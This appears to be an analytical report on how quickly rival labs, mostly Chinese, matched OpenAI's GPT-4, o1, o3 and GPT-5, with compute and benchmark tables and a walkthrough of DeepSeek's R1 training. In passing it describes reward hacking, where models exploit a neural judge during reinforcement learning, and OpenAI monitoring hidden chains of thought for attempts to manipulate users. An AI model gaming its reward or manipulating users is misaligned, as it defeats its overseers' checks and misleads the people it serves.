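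Withholding GPT-4's method did not obviously make the lag longer. DeepMind announced Gopher just over 18 months after OpenAI published GPT-3's design, whereas Anthropic matched GPT-4 in 12 months without an official description of the method. However, ChatGPT's success in late 2022 had brought in far more money and many more competitors, so GPT-4's lag might have been even shorter without the secrecy. The two cases suggest that rivals' resources and motivation can matter more than whether the leader publishes its method.

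### The compute behind the matching models

The models that matched GPT-4 used very different amounts of training compute, according to estimates by Epoch AI in its various datasets.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 |

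The figures for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are fairly reliable, because those companies published how large their models were and how much text they used. The figure for Claude 3 Opus is much less reliable. Epoch inferred it largely from how much compute other models with similar benchmark scores had needed. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the true figure. The method assumes that models with similar scores used similar compute, so it cannot show whether Anthropic's training was unusually efficient.

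DeepSeek reached about the same index score as GPT-4 with a twentieth of the compute, 14 months after GPT-4's announcement and 21 months after OpenAI finished training it. With good enough methods, a laboratory that could not have afforded to copy GPT-4 in 2023 could afford to build its equal in 2024. Meta used nearly twice GPT-4's compute. The scale of training explains much of Meta's delay but much less of DeepSeek's.

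GPT-4's scale did not remain unusual for long. In November 2023, Inflection AI, an American start-up, reported using 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Inflection-2, and Epoch estimates that Google used 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra. Google had thus exceeded GPT-4's training compute within nine months of GPT-4's announcement, before any rival had clearly matched its capability.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers have trained more than 30 models at the scale of GPT-4. It counted 33 as of mid-2025, including GPT-4 itself. The threshold was 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute. Of the 33 models, 16 have compute estimates at least as high as GPT-4's and nine have lower ones. Epoch gives no figure for the other eight, but judges from their performance and their developers' resources that they probably passed the threshold. Four of the 33 are Chinese language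 models: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Zhipu's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. Epoch found another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

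## OpenAI's o1 and the first reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

The developers that matched GPT-4 needed many chips, but the basic training method was public. OpenAI's next landmark result depended on a new training method that the company kept mostly secret. On 12 September 2024 it released o1-preview, an early version of o1, the first reasoning model. It also published scores for the stronger full version, which it released that December. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores, 4.3 months after o1-preview and explained in detail how it had trained the model.

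### What o1 did differently

A language model solves more hard problems if it writes out its intermediate steps (its chain of thought) before it answers. Until 2024, developers mostly got these steps by asking for them in the prompt or by training models on worked solutions that people had written. Worked solutions tend to leave out false starts and checking, so a model trained on them learns little about how to recover from a mistake.

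OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rewards the good attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make similar attempts more likely. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that o1 had learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one was failing.

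With this method, o1's accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and it also rose when the model had longer to think about each question. OpenAI showed both effects on the AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for the strongest American school pupils. With one attempt per question on the 2024 exams, GPT-4o got 9 per cent right, o1-preview got 45 per cent and o1 got 74 per cent. Taking o1's most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score to 83 per cent.

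Comparing o1 with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without this kind of reasoning, suggests how much the method helped. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 18 times as much as GPT-4, but it scores 137.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five points below o1.

### What OpenAI revealed and what it hid

Rivals deciding whether to pursue large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought knew from the announcement that it worked and that the gains continued as compute grew. OpenAI also published several of o1-preview's chains of thought in full, so anyone could see what the reasoning looked like.

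OpenAI did not explain how it rewarded the model, which learning algorithm it used or which problems it trained on. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that OpenAI also did not disclose the models' size or architecture. OpenAI (2024) opened its December system card for the full o1 with the same one-sentence description of the training as in its September card.

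OpenAI hid the raw reasoning, apart from the examples it published. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary. Developers who used OpenAI's API could not see the raw reasoning either, although they paid for every token of it. The programmer Simon Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought from users. It wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of, for example, an attempt to manipulate the user. For that to work, the model had to be able to write anything in its reasoning, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow company policy. It did not want to show users text without that training. It also listed "competitive advantage" as a factor. A rival with millions of o1's chains of thought could have used them for distillation.

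### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released the model and its paper on 20 January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September. The revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), covers the training data, the cost and the settings at each stage.

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model it had trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. It first used this model to make R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples.

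1. The software picked 32 questions with answers that a program could check, such as competition mathematics and programming problems.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, giving its reasoning first. An answer could run to 32,768 tokens, and DeepSeek doubled that limit late in training.
3. A program scored every answer. It compared mathematical results with the known solution and ran computer code against a set of tests. It gave equal weight to whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers.
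4. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) adjusted the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely.

DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge the reasoning. In long training runs, a model tends to exploit flaws in such a judge and get rewarded for bad answers, a problem known as reward hacking. A program that only checks whether the final number is right is much harder to exploit.

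GRPO works by comparing answers to the same question. If answer i has the reward rᵢ, its advantage Aᵢ is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 were correct, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the question. Training therefore requires problems that the model solves only some of the time.

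The algorithm then changes the parameters to increase this quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model would write answer i, divided by the probability for the version that wrote it. Raising ρᵢ for good answers and lowering it for bad ones increases the total. The "clip" term limits how much one answer can increase the total, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, ε was 10, so making a good answer more likely stopped increasing the total once the model was 11 times as likely to write it. D measures how far the model has drifted from a recent copy of itself, and β, which DeepSeek kept very small, sets the penalty for drifting.

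PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. That is difficult for long reasoning, because the model may later abandon what it has written. GRPO doesn't need the second network. But when DeepSeek compared the two on a small model, PPO did nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO reduced the computation and made training easier, but a rival that didn't know about it could probably have trained a reasoning model without it.

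R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, although no one had asked for longer ones, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and became frequent only after about step 8,000.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read, however, and mixed Chinese and English in the same answer. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages, again starting from V3-Base.

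| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| 1. First examples | Trained on thousands of readable chains of thought, mostly rewritten from R1-Zero's | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| 2. Reasoning practice | Reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
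| 3. Broader examples | Trained on about 600,000 reasoning answers and 200,000 others, such as writing and translation | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| 4. Final practice | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 87.6 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to everyday requests. The final R1 was barely better at mathematics than R1-Zero, but people would find it far more pleasant to use. DeepSeek had to use neural networks to judge answers to general requests, and it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because training with them for longer led to reward hacking.

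Turning V3-Base into R1-Zero and R1 took little computing. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 of NVIDIA's H800 chips in about 198 hours, and the reinforcement learning for R1 took another 80 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, Guo and colleagues put the cost of both models and the training examples at $294,000. That excludes the cost of V3-Base, earlier experiments and salaries. By Epoch AI's estimates, V3 accounts for about 85 per cent of R1's total training compute.

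A developer that already had a strong base model could therefore add reasoning within weeks, once it knew what to do. Developers trying to match GPT-4 had no such shortcut, which is probably the main reason they matched o1 much faster than they had matched GPT-4.

### Other early attempts

Before R1, DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website on 20 November 2024, 2.3 months after o1-preview. DeepSeek reported that the model scored higher than o1-preview on AIME but lower on GPQA Diamond. It did not publish the weights or a paper.

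About a week later, Alibaba's Qwen team released the open-weight model QwQ-32B-Preview. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, it scored 50 per cent on the AIME, five points above o1-preview's published score, but only 54.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with o1-preview's 73.3. Two Chinese companies had caught up with o1-preview in competition mathematics within eleven weeks of its release, but were still well behind in science.

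Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and reported an AIME score of 77.5 per cent. Moonshot described a similar method in its paper, with reinforcement learning on long chains of thought and no separate network to predict rewards. It did not release the weights. Two companies publishing such similar methods on the same day suggests the method was not especially hard to find by then, although both had seen OpenAI's announcement.

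Academics made slower progress with the method itself. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published its attempts as the "O1 Replication Journey". Its first report, in October 2024, described an attempt to build long chains of thought by searching through possible steps and scoring them. By November the group had switched to training a model on material distilled from o1, and reported that this model beat o1-preview on the AIME. The group warned that this shortcut would not teach researchers how to make such models. The result also showed that hiding o1's raw reasoning only partly protected it from imitation.

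### How long the match took

The January version of R1 scored about the same as the full o1 on individual tests. The table gives the scores OpenAI published in September, its later figures for the December release of o1, and DeepSeek's figures for R1.

| Test | o1-preview, September | o1, September | o1, December | R1, January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
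| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (%) | 92.3 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 90.8 |

DeepSeek copied the December figures from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty getting access to o1 from mainland China, so the two companies' test conditions may differ. R1 was clearly weaker on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, scoring 30 per cent to o1's 47. The 2025 AIME is a useful check because its questions came out too late to be in R1's training data. R1 solved 75 per cent of them and o1 solved 80.

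Four days after its release, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. The tie was in the ranking that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers.

In mathematics, R1 matched o1 4.3 months after OpenAI first published o1's scores and six weeks after it released the full model. The longer figure is the replication lag, but OpenAI improved o1 between September and December, so the model R1 had to match got better during that time.

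The ECI gives longer lags for the full o1. In Epoch AI's table, o1-preview scores 135.3 (90 per cent interval 130.1 to 138.5) and o1 scores 142.3 (140.0 to 143.9). Scores within one point count as a match, as before.

| Model | Released | ECI (90% interval) | Months from o1-preview | Months from full o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 (136.9–141.2) | 4.3 | Not matched |
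| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.6 (139.0–143.7) | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 144.0 (141.8–146.1) | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 141.8 (139.0–143.8) | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.3 (141.9–148.4) | 10.4 | 7.6 |

Anthropic was the first to come within a point of the full o1, and Google was the first to pass it. DeepSeek's updated R1 came within a point in May, and Alibaba's Qwen3 was the first Chinese model to score clearly higher than o1. R1's interval overlaps slightly with o1's, so the "not matched" in the first row is a close judgment.

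The index measures general ability, so it is a poor guide to when rivals had o1's method. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, yet it scores 134.1, barely a point below o1-preview. It got only 16 per cent on the AIME, a mathematics competition. A model could do about as well as o1-preview across many tests without long reasoning, but in late 2024 it could hardly do so in competition mathematics.

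Cloutier and colleagues estimate the open-weight lag at 8.5 months, measured from the release of o1-preview to the May 2025 version of R1. On their average of several reasoning benchmarks, the original R1 was 12.1 points behind OpenAI's model. That is surprising if the model was o1-preview, which R1 beat by 35 points on the AIME. They may have tested the full o1 but measured the lag from the preview's release. If so, the 8.5 months runs from OpenAI's first announcement to an open-weight match for the full o1, and the lag from the full o1's own release is under six months.

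They also say that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1 was much better at exam questions than at longer practical tasks. DeepSeek reported little improvement over V3 in software engineering, because the tests were too slow for large-scale reinforcement learning.

The best single estimate of the lag is 4.3 months, based mainly on the AIME, with R1 as the matching model. For a Chinese developer to reach broad parity with the full o1, the estimate is roughly six to eight months from the December release.

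### Whether DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's work

In the first days after R1's release, Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on X and said its paper showed that the company had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. At about the same time, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish that evidence.

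Both statements could be true. DeepSeek could have worked out the reinforcement learning method for itself and still used OpenAI's outputs as data to improve the model it started from.

In DeepSeek's revised paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They say they did not intentionally add OpenAI's text in the final phase of that training. In its replies to *Nature*'s reviewers, DeepSeek also denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

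The dates suggest that DeepSeek did not develop its reasoning model by copying o1. The training text for V3-Base ended in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out, so any OpenAI answers in it should have come from older models that did not reason at length. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, which would have made it hard to copy in bulk. DeepSeek researchers had published GRPO in February 2024, in work on mathematical problems, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

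R1-Zero is the strongest evidence that DeepSeek did more than imitate o1. Its AIME score rose by 62 points through trial and error, with a program checking the answers, and imitation cannot easily explain that rise. DeepSeek got a similar effect by training a smaller Qwen model in the same way, which brought it to 47 per cent on the AIME. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that distillation can fully explain how models learn to reason, which is that learning to reason typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning on the model itself.

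DeepSeek's account does not rule out some help from OpenAI. The paper's statement about OpenAI's text covers only the training of the base model, but R1's later stages reused examples from V3's instruction training, and DeepSeek had V3 rewrite some of the reasoning. Outsiders cannot inspect the data, so they cannot tell how much OpenAI's text contributed, if at all. Any contribution is more likely to have affected R1's general knowledge and manner than its ability to reason.

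Even if DeepSeek used none of OpenAI's outputs, it did not discover the method in isolation. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something can be done, others put much more effort into doing it. DeepSeek has not said when it began work on R1. If it began before OpenAI's announcement in September 2024, the research took longer than 4.3 months, but if it began afterwards, the announcement may have prompted the whole project.

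Cloutier and colleagues also mention earlier hints, including an OpenAI paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and the company's hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker programs that plan ahead. By mid-2024, they say, every major laboratory was publishing research on using more compute at answer time. The paper on individual steps may have sent some rivals in a less useful direction, since DeepSeek succeeded by rewarding only the final answer and the format.

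### Q* and the age of the method

The earliest credible report of the work inside OpenAI dates from 22 November 2023, days after the board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters reported that staff researchers had written to the board about a potentially powerful discovery, and that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might be a breakthrough. Its source said the system could solve primary-school mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. The Information, a technology news site, published a similar account the same day.

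In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was developing reasoning technology under the code name Strawberry, and that the project had previously been called Q*. When o1-preview came out that September, Brown, who had worked on it, publicly identified it as Strawberry. The link between Strawberry and o1 is therefore firm, but the link between Q* and Strawberry depends on anonymous sources.

Q* and o1 probably belonged to the same line of research. It is much less certain that OpenAI already had o1's training method in November 2023, because a system could solve primary-school problems in several other ways. OpenAI has not published a history of the project.

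If the method did exist by then, OpenAI had it for at least 14 months before R1 appeared, more than three times the public lag. The 2023 reports did little to shorten that period directly, because they included a name and a rumour about mathematics but didn't describe a technique. Outsiders spent months guessing that "Q*" stood for a combination of Q-learning and A*, well-known algorithms for choosing actions and finding paths, but DeepSeek used neither to train R1.

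## Coding and agent models, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek's R1 caught up with o1 on exam questions. By late 2025 the leading laboratories were competing on longer tasks, such as fixing a large program or preparing a set of accounts. A model that does such tasks is called an agent. It needs a harness, a program that lets it use a computer. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. One task can take hundreds of these rounds.

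Cloutier and colleagues credit Anthropic with the first good combination of model and harness, Claude Code, which came out in May 2025. They say most experts think agents became reliable with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025.

### Why long tasks are harder to test

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. An agent that has to take 100 correct steps and cannot undo a mistake will finish 37 per cent of its tasks if it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and 61 per cent if it gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time. The effect is weaker in practice because real agents can often notice and fix their errors. Even so, two models that do equally well on short questions can still differ a lot as agents.

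Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in November 2025, shows this well. CAISI (2025) compared it with two older American models.

| Test (scores in %) | Kimi K2 Thinking, Nov 2025 | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| SMT 2025, competition mathematics | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repair | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
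| CVE-Bench, cyber security | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 |

The Chinese model was level with GPT-5 in the first two rows. At software repair it was ten points behind Opus 4, which was more than five months old.

An agent's score also depends on its harness and on how long the tester lets it work. CAISI uses one simple harness for every model and caps the number of tokens, and its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'. Using the same setup makes the comparison between models fair, but it leaves out the developer's own harness, which is part of what customers pay for. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on their tests, yet users had a better experience with Opus 4.5 because Anthropic's harness was better.

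Marking is also harder. AA-Briefcase, a private test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), asks models to produce spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups from thousands of files, and its score has to combine correctness with the quality of the analysis and presentation. One recent model took nearly an hour per task.

### Matching o3 and GPT-5

In early 2026, no Chinese model had yet scored above OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index. The table gives lags based on Epoch AI's May 2026 refit of the index, in which o3 scores 147.3 and GPT-5 scores 150.0.

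| Landmark | Rival model | Date | ECI | Months from announcement | Months from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version (Google) | 17 June 2025 | 146.7 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| o3 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| o3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| o3 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 13.2 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
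| GPT-5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 31 March 2026 | 149.1 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 matched o3 only under the one-point rule. Kimi K2.5 scored higher than o3, but by slightly less than a point, so the same rule counts this as a tie. Qwen 3.6 Plus was almost two points ahead of o3 at the end of March, nearly a year after o3's release. The uncertainty intervals for all these models overlap heavily.

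For o3, the lag from release is probably more informative than the lag from announcement, because Epoch tested the version released in April 2025, which OpenAI may have improved in the four months after announcing the model. Counted from release, the first Chinese match took 7.5 months for o3 and 7.8 months for GPT-5, so the Chinese lag hardly changed. American rivals took two to three and a half months.

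Moonshot matched o3 with K2.5, a model trained at a smaller scale than GPT-5. Epoch estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a quarter of its estimate for GPT-4.

### Two lags for Kimi K2.6

Cloutier and colleagues compared Kimi K2.6 with Opus 4.5 on four benchmarks covering software engineering, research and office work. K2.6 averaged 56.3 points and overtook Opus 4.5, which had come out 4.8 months earlier. That gap is a little over half the 8.5 months they found open-weight models took to catch up with o1.

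The short lag depends on choosing Opus 4.5 as the landmark. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and did better on the same benchmarks, and it took six months for an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to pass GPT-5.2.

K2.6 also scores higher than Opus 4.5 on the Epoch index, by 151.6 to 149.9. But Opus 4.5 scores no higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. K2.6 came out 8.4 months after GPT-5, the first American model at about that level. Opus 4.5 was a landmark for coding agents, but Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier, was better in general ability.

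The 8.4 months is an upper limit on Moonshot's lag, because K2.6 scores 1.6 points more than GPT-5. An American model, Gemini 3 Pro, had already passed K2.6's score five months before K2.6 came out. Because laboratories release models at intervals, we can conclude from the index only that K2.6 was between 5.0 and 8.4 months behind. The 4.8-month figure is still right for how soon a rival could match Opus 4.5 at agent work, as far as these four benchmarks measure it.

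### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in the same month as K2.6. CAISI based its eight-month estimate on V4 Pro's results on nine benchmarks in five fields.

| Field | Test (scores in %) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
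| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

CAISI's statistical method closely resembles Epoch's, but it estimates the difficulty of each question instead of each benchmark, and it omits the slope for simplicity. On CAISI's scale, 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, each give or take about 28 points. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75 per cent chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93 per cent chance.

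To turn points into months, CAISI placed 35 models on this scale using 16 benchmarks and plotted them by release date. It then drew one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The American line is roughly eight months ahead.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond result, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the low scores. CAISI's evaluation is still open to other objections.

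Each of the five fields counts equally, so CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each make up a fifth of the total, while each mathematics test makes up a fifteenth. V4 Pro did badly on both of the heavily weighted tests, and CAISI estimated its CTF-Archive-Diamond score from only some of the tasks. Weighting all nine tests equally would help V4 Pro, which beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. But every model in the table scored above 90 per cent in mathematics, so those tests could hardly reveal a lag.

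CAISI said V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, but this comparison is also less direct than it sounds because CAISI's table of scores leaves out GPT-5. CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking does include GPT-5 scores, and V4 Pro did better on all four tests for which both models have scores.

| Test (scores in %) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 63 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 87 |
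| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 |
| SMT 2025 | 96 | 92 |

CAISI may have changed its test settings between the two evaluations. If it did not, V4 Pro clearly surpassed GPT-5 on these older public tests, and its lower overall rating must come from the newer tests.

Outsiders cannot check PortBench because CAISI keeps the questions private. CAISI is also part of the Department of Commerce, which sets the export rules for the chips Chinese laboratories want, so some readers will want evidence from another source. Epoch's index put K2.6, the other leading Chinese model that April, slightly above GPT-5. On that evidence, eight months is roughly right for general ability, though perhaps a little too long.

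The same disagreement came up with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. In CAISI's tests, it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, far below Opus 4.8's 61 per cent and no better than V4 Pro. CAISI's estimate of a six-month overall lag for GLM-5.2 agrees with what Cloutier and colleagues found using different tests, which makes it one of the better-supported estimates of 2026.

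### Kimi K3 and the American lead

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model up to then. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that America's "commanding lead" was gone, mainly because K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test of building web pages. The article also noted that K3 cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8, and that both American companies had newer models on the way.

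Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Fable 5 on only 12 and lost to it on more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work. None was a serious test of mathematics, and none covered cyber security or very long documents.

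Independent results were more mixed.

| Independent test | Kimi K3 | American model |
|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend, web pages rated by users | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| GDPval-AA, agent tasks | 1,668 | 1,760 (Fable 5) |
| AA-Briefcase, private office tasks | 1,543 | 1,574 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | 39% | close to 90% (best models) |

The Decoder reported the first and last rows, and the middle two come from Artificial Analysis. The first three tests use Elo ratings, which summarise head-to-head comparisons. Under the usual Elo formula, the 31-point gap on AA-Briefcase means Fable 5 would win about 54 per cent of comparisons with K3. K3 scored 727 points higher than its predecessor, K2.6, on this private test, so the improvement in office work was real and very large.

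Artificial Analysis (2026) judged K3 comparable overall to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the latter then 49 days old. K3 was much further behind in mathematics, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, from the previous December. In cyber security, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest leading models.

The measured lag therefore depends heavily on the index. For each index, scaling01 identified the American models that scored just above and just below K3 and counted the months since their releases. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into a score out of 100, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of that index.

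Epoch had not yet published an index score for K3, so scaling01 estimated it at 155.5 (90 per cent interval 153.9 to 158.2) from the available benchmark results, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The estimate is unofficial and based on the first days of testing, but it fits the pattern of strong agent work and weak mathematics. Axios was roughly right about web design and everyday coding, but wrong about general ability.

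Even the shorter lag applies only to public models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. It adds that both American companies very likely have far better models internally. Anthropic had already announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April without releasing it to the public.

K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), after new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) overtook it. The drop reflects the pace of American releases more than K3's quality. Since late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average, by Cloutier and colleagues' count, compared with every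 120 days in the period that began with o1.

### August to December 2026

Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. It scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That score tied K3 and was three points behind Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.

The gap was wider on a newer test, Terminal-Bench 3.0, in which agents work through a computer's command line. GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 per cent and Opus 5 scored 42.7 per cent, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported in Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*. GLM-5.2 had scored 4.6 per cent two months earlier. Z.ai may have made a much better agent, or it may have trained GLM-5.3 on similar tasks, and a public score is not enough to tell which.

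In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of K3 that used much more computing power in the later stages of training. It scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Moonshot's figures in The Tribune's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2 per cent.

An outside analysis that month, by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, also suggested the gap was closing. The best Chinese model on LiveBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 81.1 points against the American leader's 83.4. That gap of 3 per cent was down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

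A month later, in late November, the Artificial Analysis index seemed to show the opposite. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, had 47, Tom's Hardware reported. The gap between the best American and Chinese models had grown from 3 points in August to 18.

Much of that growth comes from a change in the index. Artificial Analysis had revised its method in the preceding weeks and added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. K3 scored 60 in August, and its successor scored 47 in November. Moonshot is unlikely to have made its model that much worse, so the new scale must be a good deal harsher. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on it, which suggests that Anthropic's progress also accounts for some of the gap.

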